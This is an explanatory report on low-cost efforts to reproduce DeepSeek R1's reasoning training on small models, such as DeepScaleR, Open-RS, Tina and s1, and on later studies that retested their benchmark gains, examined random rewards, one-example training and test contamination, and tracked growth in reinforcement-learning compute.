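| 8,000 tokens | 0–1,040 | 8 | 1,024 | 22.9% → 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,040–1,520 | 32 | 2,048 | 33% → 43% |
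| 24,000 tokens | 1,520 onwards | 32 | 2,048 | 38% → 43% |

Limiting the length of answers saves computing because the computation needed grows faster than the length. The model attends to all the earlier tokens when it generates a new one, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. An answer of 24,000 tokens needs nine times as much computation for attention as one of 8,000, and three times as much for everything else. In a simple training loop, each step also lasts until the longest answer is finished, so a few long answers can hold up all the chips.

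Training also favours reasoning that finishes within the limit, because an answer that reaches the limit has no final result and scores 0. The model scored 22.9% at the start of the first stage, about six points below its usual score, presumably because the limit cut off some answers that would have been right. By the end of that stage it scored 33%, and the team paid for longer answers only after that. DeepSeek had seen a similar effect in R1-Zero, whose accuracy and answer length both jumped when the company doubled the limit at step 8,200.

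Agentica reports that the second stage ended at 43% and the third began at 38%, but does not explain the drop. It is therefore unclear whether the third and last stage added five points or almost nothing, since that depends on which figure is right.

The whole run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, which Luo and colleagues priced at $4,500, or $1.18 an hour. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its newer chips, it would have cost $7,600. Luo and colleagues estimated that following R1's schedule directly, with about 8,000 steps and answers of 32,000 tokens or more, would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours even for a model this small. That is about 18 times as many hours, and would cost about $83,000 at $1.18 an hour.

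Nobody ran the longer schedule, so the saving is an estimate. Shorter answers explain only part of it, because DeepScaleR also stopped early, after roughly 1,700 steps. If the steps in both schedules were the same size, stopping early would account for nearly a factor of five, and shorter answers for most of the remaining factor of four. DeepScaleR could probably stop early because its model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's examples.

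The final model scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 answers to each problem. Its score rose from 62.9% to 73.6% on the 2023 AMC, and from 43.3% to 50.0% on a set of olympiad problems.

### Open-RS: the same start for $42

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, tried to improve the same model on a far smaller budget. They allowed themselves four A40 GPUs, which are slower and cheaper than A100s, for 24 hours. They put the cost at $42, or 44 cents per GPU-hour. With so little memory, they could sample only six answers at a time and had to keep them under about 4,000 tokens. They made three attempts and called the resulting models Open-RS1, 2 and 3:

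| | Training problems | Longest answer | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 62.9% | 28.8% |
| Open-RS1 | 18,615, mostly hard | 4,096 tokens | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Open-RS2 | 7,000, easy and hard | 3,584 tokens | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Open-RS3 | The same 7,000 | 3,584 tokens | 72.5% | 46.7% |

The reward for Open-RS3 was changed so that short correct answers scored higher than long ones. The paper's summary lists 80% on AMC and 46.7% on AIME together, but no single model reached both.

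The gains came within 50 to 100 steps and did not last. In the first attempt, AMC accuracy fell below 60% after 200 steps, lower than before training. Answers grew longer again, and some became unreadable or switched to other languages. In the second attempt, performance also declined after 150 to 200 steps. In the third, Dang and Ngo told the model to reply only in English, but it began using other languages again after 200 steps.

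They partly blamed the length limit, and DeepSeek's data supports this explanation. The starting model had learned from mathematical solutions averaging about 6,100 tokens, so the limit of 3,584 was well below its usual length. Training could quickly teach the model to be briefer, but solutions to hard problems may not have fitted. DeepScaleR started with a limit about twice as high and then raised it.

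Dang and Ngo published versions of the models from 50 or 100 steps into training, before the decline. The first attempt ran for about 500 steps in a full day. If the others ran at a similar speed, an equally good model might have cost as little as $4, whereas three full days of training would have cost $126. Dang and Ngo also tracked scores on AMC and MATH-500 throughout training. If they used those scores to decide which versions to keep, the published results on those two tests are probably somewhat too high.

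The AIME result is also less certain than it looks. Open-RS3 solved 14 of the 30 problems, while the other two models solved 9 each. But Open-RS2 used the same training problems as Open-RS3 and had nearly the same average over five tests (55.7%, against 56.3%), so either the change in reward or luck could explain the five-problem gap.

### Tina: training a small addition to the model

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, reduced the cost further. At the University of Southern California, they used the same starting model and the training problems from DeepScaleR, Open-RS and similar projects, but left the model's original weights unchanged. Instead they trained a small addition to them, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. If *W* is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

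W′ = W + BA

apart from a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, *B* might have 1,000 rows and 32 columns, and *A* 32 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The main saving is in memory, because training software normally stores several extra values for every number it adjusts. The model still needs all its weights to write answers, so LoRA does little to speed up that part of the work.

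This allowed Wang and colleagues to train on two L40S GPUs, which rented for about $1 an hour each. Unusually, they also published the cost of their other experiments:

| | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, up to the point where they kept it | $8 | $1 | $9 |
| The whole run that produced it | $14 | $17 | $31 |
| All experiments in the paper | $396 | $130 | $526 |

The headline figure of $9 is less than 2% of the $526 total, which itself seems to exclude some preliminary runs that the researchers mention. The total was also low partly because they took most of their settings from Open-RS and Hugging Face's Open-R1 software instead of searching for their own. In the run that produced the best model, testing cost more than training.

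Wang and colleagues also tested the earlier models again under identical conditions, with one answer to each problem:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 41.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 11 | 8 | 48.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 13 | 6 | 46.1% |
| Best Tina model | 13 | 8 | 50.6% |

Open-RS3 beat DeepScaleR on the 2024 problems but trailed it on the 2025 ones, solving only one more than the starting model. The best Tina model had the highest average score, but the comparison favours it because Wang and colleagues picked the best of several saved versions by their scores on these tests, while each competitor had only one version.

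Their other experiments show how unreliable a single attempt at AIME is. They trained five models on the same 1,390 problems, with LoRA additions of different sizes. The models' averages over six tests ranged only from 47.0% to 48.9%, but the number of AIME 2024 problems they solved ranged from 6 to 14, and one model solved fewer than the starting model.

The amount of training data also made little difference. Wang and colleagues trained models on seven sets of between 1,390 and 93,700 problems, and all seven models averaged between 48.2% and 50.6%. They suggest that this kind of training quickly teaches the model to present its reasoning in the format that earns rewards, without changing its underlying knowledge. Their evidence is that models usually peaked shortly before or around when their formatting scores or answer lengths became unstable. The early peaks in Open-RS fit this explanation,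 but none of the experiments rewarded format alone, which would test it more directly.

### Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO: imitation alone

Wang and colleagues group DeepScaleR and Open-RS with Sky-T1 and s1 as "open-source reasoning replicas", although Sky-T1 and s1 used no reinforcement learning. The NovaSky team, from the same Berkeley laboratory as DeepScaleR, released Sky-T1 in early January 2025, shortly before R1. They trained it on reasoning generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that Alibaba had made available to download the previous November.

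According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the team had QwQ solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, discarded the wrong solutions and had GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on the resulting 17,000 examples. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 chips, or 152 GPU-hours, and cost about $450. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for QwQ.

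The $450 covers only the final training run. NovaSky first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. An early 32-billion-parameter version scored 43.3% after training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems. Adding programming examples lowered its score to 36.7%, and NovaSky had to add harder problems in both subjects to restore it. DeepSeek's results show that much smaller students can learn by imitation, but DeepSeek used a stronger teacher and about 47 times as many examples as NovaSky.

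*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same chat model and used only 1,000 examples. The team selected the questions for difficulty, variety and quality from a pool of 59,029, by Dang and Ngo's count. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the reasoning in the first version came from Google's Gemini, and the team later replaced it with reasoning from R1 to make s1.1.

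They also found a simple way to control how long the model reasons. To shorten an answer, their software ends the reasoning section early, and the model has to give its result. To lengthen one, the software adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, and the model continues, sometimes finding a mistake. This method, called budget forcing, raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. It requires no extra training, but longer answers make each use of the model more expensive.

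Training on so few examples is very cheap. Training Sky-T1 on three passes through its 17,000 examples took 152 GPU-hours. At the same speed, one pass through 1,000 examples of similar length would take about three GPU-hours and cost $9, and ten passes would cost less than $100. Almost all the spending behind s1 therefore went into the chat model, the teacher and the selection of examples.

*LIMO* (2025) used even fewer examples, 817 by Zhang and colleagues' count. One pass through them would cost about $7 at Sky-T1's speed. The paper, titled "Less is More for Reasoning", argues that a few well-chosen examples are enough. Several of its researchers had worked on the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, which warned against relying on distillation.

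*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of training on 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in a pretrained model. This is plausible for a strong 32-billion-parameter model, since a thousand solutions can hardly teach competition mathematics from scratch. But it probably doesn't hold for every pretrained model. NovaSky's smaller models gained little from several thousand examples, and a chat model such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has had far more training than a base model.

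### What "surpassing o1-preview" amounted to

DeepScaleR, Open-RS and s1 all claimed to beat o1-preview, and NovaSky claimed to match it:

| | Started from | Method | AIME 2024 | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation, 17,000 examples | 16.7% → 43.3% | $450 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation, 1,000 examples | 57% after training, with budget forcing | – |
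| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student | Reinforcement learning, 40,000 problems | 28.8% → 43.1% | $4,500 |
| Open-RS3 | The same student | Reinforcement learning, 7,000 problems | 28.8% → 46.7% | $42 |
| Best Tina model | The same student | Reinforcement learning with LoRA, 7,000 problems | 23.3% → 43.3% | $9 |

Whether DeepScaleR beat o1-preview on AIME depends on which o1-preview score is used. Luo and colleagues compared DeepScaleR's 43.1% with 40.0% for o1-preview, a figure NovaSky had also used. A score of 40.0% is exactly 12 of 30 problems, so it may come from a single attempt. OpenAI had reported 44.6%, which would put DeepScaleR slightly behind. Either way, the gap was smaller than one problem, which is worth 3.3 points. DeepScaleR had a clearer lead on MATH-500, where it scored 87.8%. Luo and colleagues listed o1-preview at 81.4%, while Dang and Ngo cite 85.5%.

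The s1 result is stronger, though "up to 27%" makes the lead sound larger than it was. That figure appears to be a relative difference on AIME, where s1 solved 17 problems and scored 56.7%. This is 12 percentage points above OpenAI's 44.6%, or 27% higher in relative terms.

The claim that the small models surpass o1-preview does not hold outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, NovaSky reports a score of 75.2% for o1-preview. When Wang and colleagues tested DeepScaleR, it scored 31.8%, the same as its starting model and not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Sky-T1 scored 56.8%, still 18 points below o1-preview.

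The evidence that DeepScaleR improved on its starting model is much stronger than the evidence that it beats o1-preview. The $4,500 of training added 14.3 points on AIME 2024, or about four more problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts, and scores also rose on four other mathematics tests. But the starting model already accounted for 28.8 of the final 43.1 points on AIME, and much of that ability came from R1.

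## March 2025 onwards: tests of what the cheap runs had reproduced

Most of the cheap projects tested their own models on small exams, with settings they had chosen. In the spring of 2025, other researchers began to check the results. They retested the released models under equal conditions, gave the starting models hundreds of attempts at each problem, and repeated the training with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Many gains shrank, and much of the remaining improvement drew on ability the starting models already had. Two of the larger runs, DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero, held up well.

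### Retesting the scores

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the released models with the same software on the same type of chip. They tuned the settings for each model and averaged its scores over ten runs on each AIME exam.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" first measured how much a score varies when only the random seed changes, the number that determines which tokens the software randomly draws. It tested ten models of 1.5 billion parameters: the smallest model distilled from R1, and nine that other groups had trained from that model. Depending on the model, single-run scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 3.3 to 7.7 points, or about one to two problems. Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its tokens, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same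 model on a different computing cluster shifted them by up to 8 points.

Averaging many runs removes the luck of the draw, but it can't remove the luck of which 30 problems the examiners set. Suppose a model solves problem *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and *p̄* is its average over all the problems the examiners might have set. If it answers each of *n* problems once, the variance of its score is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n* = Var(*p*ᵢ) / *n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] / *n*

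The first term on the right comes from the choice of problems and the second from the randomness of the answers. For a score of 43% on 30 problems, the total gives a standard error of 9 points. If the model always solved some problems and never solved the others, all 9 points would come from the choice of problems, but in practice the share is smaller. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% in the retest and varied by 6.6 points from run to run, which leaves roughly 6 points from the choice of problems. Sampling more answers does not reduce that part. Two models tested on the same problems have much of this error in common, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score.

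Here are some of the retested scores next to the ones the projects had published. An arrow marks a model trained from the one above it without an arrow:

| | AIME 2024, first reported | AIME 2024, retested | AIME 2025, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| → Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| → DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6% or 16.7% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
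| → SimpleRL-Zoo | 24.0% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| → Dr. GRPO | 43.3% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| → SimpleRL-Zoo | 15.6% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| → Open-Reasoner-Zero | 17.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |

Open-RS3's gain of 18 points shrank to one, which is well within the noise, and the other two Open-RS models did no better. The $42 budget therefore bought no measurable improvement. DeepScaleR's $4,500 budget bought a measurable gain of about 8 points on each exam. With ten runs per model, the standard error of that difference is only 2 to 3 points.

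Hochlehnert and colleagues open their paper with a chart in which every improvement on the small model distilled from R1, including DeepScaleR's, falls within that model's range of scores across runs. But the chart compares averages with single runs, which is too strict a test, and in the text they treat DeepScaleR as the exception.

The results for models trained from a base model are mixed. The Dr. GRPO model was no better than its starting model on AIME 2025, but it improved on larger tests, from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on a set of olympiad problems. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model, though, scored 82.9% and 41.3% on those two tests. Only one model trained from a base model, Open-Reasoner-Zero's, beat Alibaba's version by a wide margin on most of the tests.

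Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the lower scores on the 2025 exam as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits, meaning that it improves results on familiar tests more than the underlying skill. The table supports this only in part. Even without reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so either the 2025 exam was harder or the model had already seen the 2024 one. The gains from reinforcement learning are a fairer comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both exams and DeepScaleR about 8 on both, while the Dr. GRPO model gained 7 on the 2024 exam and none on the 2025 exam.

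Models trained to imitate R1's reasoning did well on both exams. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 19.0% and 21.0%, up from 12.3% and 7.3% for the chat model it started from. OpenThinker2, which learned from a much larger set of examples, scored 53.0% and 41.0%.

### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks too large if the starting model's score is too low. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.6% on AIME 2024 before training and 24.0% after, a gain of about 15 points. In the retest, the scores were 20.7% and 22.7%, a gain of 2 points. Correcting only the starting score cuts SimpleRL-Zoo's gain to about 3 points.

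Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for the same problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Prabhu had also worked on the retest. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a score well below Alibaba's official figure or the retested one. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one does in a proper test. The three researchers list ordinary causes, such as software that fails to find the answer in the model's text, a poor choice of temperature, a low limit on length, and prompts without worked examples. A tester can fix all of these without training the model. They argue that training that mainly teaches a model to cope with a badly designed test has not taught it to reason.

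Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models. A better test might have raised the trained models' scores too, so their comparison doesn't show how large the gains were, or whether there were any.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

When a gain survives retesting, the model may be solving problems it could never solve before, or it may be more often solving ones it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by measuring pass@k for large values of *k*.

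For mathematics they used models that other groups had released, including Qwen and Llama models from SimpleRL-Zoo, the Dr. GRPO model and DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. They compared each with its own base model, gave both the same prompt, and drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, they estimated pass@k for that problem as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

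where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one correct answer out of four, for example, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50%.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, including all 19 that SimpleRL-Zoo's trained version solved. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

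They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and tested it as they went:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

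Pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose. The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so by then the model was mostly memorizing the training answers.

The choice of algorithm made little difference at this scale. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and the models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% on the new problems with one attempt. All of these scores were more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. DAPO, which discards groups that give no training signal, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others.

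The 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, by contrast, stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if it had learned methods from R1 that its base model lacked. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported figures that fit this. DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning, led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The small s1.1 model, trained to imitate R1, led by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten.

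Guessing could explain part of the base models' success. On AIME, 1,024 random numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining ones. Setting aside one unclear case, the base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Programming problems are a stronger check because a guess almost never passes a set of test cases.

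Even so, one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning reached its answer by luck. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Later it writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel and give the correct answer, 73. The model's formula is right, so this is not a blind guess, but a careful marker would not give it full credit.

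Scale is a more serious objection. The run in the table produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model past its base model. An earlier result also counted against their finding. SimpleRL-Zoo's trained Mistral-Small-24B had stayed at least 13 points ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts, and they did not test that model. In their favor, DAPO's run was far larger than theirs, and its base model also overtook the trained model.

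Researchers at Nvidia responded with ProRL, a project that trained a small model for much longer than the cheap runs had. They reported that the trained model solved problems its starting model failed even with the largest number of attempts they tested. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarizes this side's argument as saying that reinforcement learning can find new solutions and then strengthen them, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The survey also gives the opposing argument, that training never introduces a token choice the base model would not make, so it can only select among the choices the base model already has.

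The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense all solutions are "already there", but the number of attempts needed to find one matters more. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will almost certainly count it as unsolvable. Most people would say the model had gained a new ability if training on easier, related problems raised the rate to one in ten, even though the training only reinforced text the model had generated itself. A short run on familiar problems is unlikely to produce this effect.

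Later work mostly supports this reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and about a quarter of them on any single sampled attempt. The study attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting and finds a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training. These problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence about olympiad questions. The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

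Most of the cheap replications were short training runs on well-known kinds of problem, so they probably reproduced a gain in reliability. This gain is useful because a user normally gets only one answer, but it is a smaller achievement than getting a model to discover how to reason.

### Training with random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this idea to its limit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems and changed only what they rewarded. The model's MATH-500 score before training was 49.4%, and it rose by these amounts:

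| Rewarded answers | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 points |
| Ones that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Ones that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half, chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any with a result in the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and two thirds on AIME 2024. Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse with the meaningless rewards.

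The researchers traced much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B is asked for the distance between two points, for instance, it writes a short Python program and then predicts the output token by token, because it can't run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with every kind of meaningless reward raised the share of answers using code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model had switched from prose to code.

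Shao and colleagues argue that clipping explains how random rewards can reinforce what a model already does most often. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push an answer's probability up as often as down, and the effects should cancel. But as the DAPO team had noted, a token that is already very likely can never reach the upper clipping limit. Only the lower limit, which restricts decreases in probability, can apply to it, so over many updates likely tokens tend to become likelier.

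To test this, they switched clipping off in three ways. None of those runs reproduced the steady gain within 650 steps, and repeats with other random seeds went up or down by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted the model towards whichever option it had chosen more often before training, while REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, did not.

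Other researchers doubt that clipping fully explains the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, cites calculations in which the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and experiments in which models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards. It describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

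The gains in *Spurious Rewards* also depend on the starting score. It was one of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500, not 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the coin toss added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14, assuming that the better test would have left the trained scores unchanged. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of irrelevant text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt, about as much as the coin toss added when measured from 49.4%.

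A 20-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from correct answers. Several of the cheap replications used this model family and similar tests. Their rewards may still have mattered. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards produced the largest gains and were the only ones that reliably helped OLMo2. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math's use of code also rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in prose improved.

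### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reward and cut the training set to one problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write eight answers to each copy. With their best problem, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when they trained it on 1,209 problems.

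Another problem that worked well asks what wind speed would put a pressure of 32 pounds on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the data set gives 12.8. Before training, the model already wrote 12.7 in 58% of its answers and 12.8 in 6%. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate of two answers the model could already produce, and it is hard to see what mathematics the model could have learned from that.

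In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues state that 29 of the 37.6 points came from format correction, meaning fixes to how the model presented its answers, and only 8.6 went beyond it. They add that format correction also explains a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems. When they removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied answers, the score still rose by 27.4 points.

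Training on one problem saved data but very little computing, because the model still wrote 1,024 answers at every step. Within 100 steps it solved its one problem almost every time, but its average over six tests kept rising long after that, by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in one run. A 2,000-step run takes about 2 million answers, not many fewer than DAPO's. To rank candidate problems, the researchers had also trained the model on all 1,209 of them for 500 steps and looked for those on which its success rate varied most. That search was largely unnecessary, since nearly every problem they tried raised the MATH-500 score by about 30% or more, except those the model could hardly ever solve.

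Researchers disagree about whether the result holds for other models. Wang, Yang and colleagues report similar gains for a small Llama model. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such contradictory findings to how well a model already suits the task. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to other subjects and reports that one specially written problem combining several sciences improved a model more than much larger training sets did.

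The success of a small project's short run on Qwen2.5-Math therefore probably doesn't depend on a large set of problems. In the Tina experiments, too, the size of the training set had made little difference.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Qwen2.5-Math may also have done well on MATH-500 because its pretraining data included the problems. *Checking the Checkers* tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. No model could guess the exact wording of half the problems, so their text must have been in Qwen's training data. On a new test that could not have been in that data, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains.

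AIME 2025 is a second clean test, because its problems appeared after all the models that Shao and colleagues used had been trained. On it, meaningless rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on such results and hypothesizes that meaningless rewards push Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

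Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved well-known test problems after researchers changed the numbers. It stopped writing code when they kept the mathematics but changed the story around it. Shao and colleagues infer that it had seen many worked solutions with code during pretraining. On that view, the model has learned which method goes with which kind of question and applies it to new numbers. This is somewhere between memorising and reasoning, and it will produce high scores on a test made of familiar question types.

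Among the cheap replications' results, those on MATH-500 and on AIME papers from before 2025 are the most doubtful, particularly for Qwen2.5-Math. Open-Reasoner-Zero's and DeepScaleR's gains on AIME 2025 are much more reliable. So are the results of TinyZero and Logic-RL, because a program generated their puzzles and the models can't have seen most of them before. These puzzles were the narrowest tasks and looked least impressive as imitations of R1, but they gave some of the cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning had worked.

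### Why Qwen responded and Llama often did not

Nearly all the cheap runs from base models started from Qwen. SimpleRL-Zoo also tried Llama-3.1-8B, whose AIME score did not move.

Shao and colleagues' experiments on code show how much a model's habits before training matter. Without any training, they made each model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python". The MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 15.0 points, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote Python in 92% of its answers, but only 40% of those were right, compared with 62% of the rest. Training made this model use code less, which accounted for 94% of its average gain. The same procedure made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more, so both models came to rely more on the method they were already better at. A Llama model that never wrote code could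 not improve quickly by switching methods in this way.

Gandhi and colleagues studied the difference using Countdown, the game from TinyZero. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model of the same size and found that Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backed out of dead ends more often than Llama did. Llama improved too when they first trained it on examples of these habits. This fits the observation by Zeng's and Liu's groups that some base models often checked their own work before any reinforcement learning.

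More pretraining on mathematics can also close the gap, as Liu and colleagues had found with a small Llama model. The OctoThinker project later made Llama models respond similarly.

Models from the same family can also differ. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that one version of OLMo-2 changed more than another when both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They conclude that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that a model is already capable of, and that even random updates can then reinforce some of it.

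Weak starting habits may also explain part of DeepSeek's early failure with small models, and they complicate any claim about what $30 of training can achieve. If the Berkeley group had used a Llama model of similar size for TinyZero, it might well have spent the same money, seen little improvement, and concluded that the method needed a much larger model.

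## Mid-2025 to late 2026: large reinforcement learning runs and the small ones beside them

During 2025, the leading companies put far more computing into reinforcement learning than DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A Meta-led group spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how much that computing improves results. Small projects continued on budgets of thousands of dollars, and a few matched much larger models in competition mathematics.

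### From a small addition to a large part of training

In December 2024 reinforcement learning still took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model and only 5,000, or 0.2% as many, for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned it into a chatbot, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Training R1-Zero from the same base model took 101,000 GPU-hours, or 3.8% of the pretraining total.

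OpenAI has disclosed only how o3's training compute compares with that of earlier models. Its presentation of o3 included a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute, on which o3 had used ten times as much as o1, its predecessor by only four months. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis from spring 2025, argues that it was probably the reinforcement learning stage alone. The chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and such a score would be implausible if that were all the compute used to train it.

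*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar leap between Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence for GPT-5 is indirect. *How well does RL scale* reports that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two tests. The essay found the same threefold gap between o1 and o3, so GPT-5 may have had another tenfold increase.

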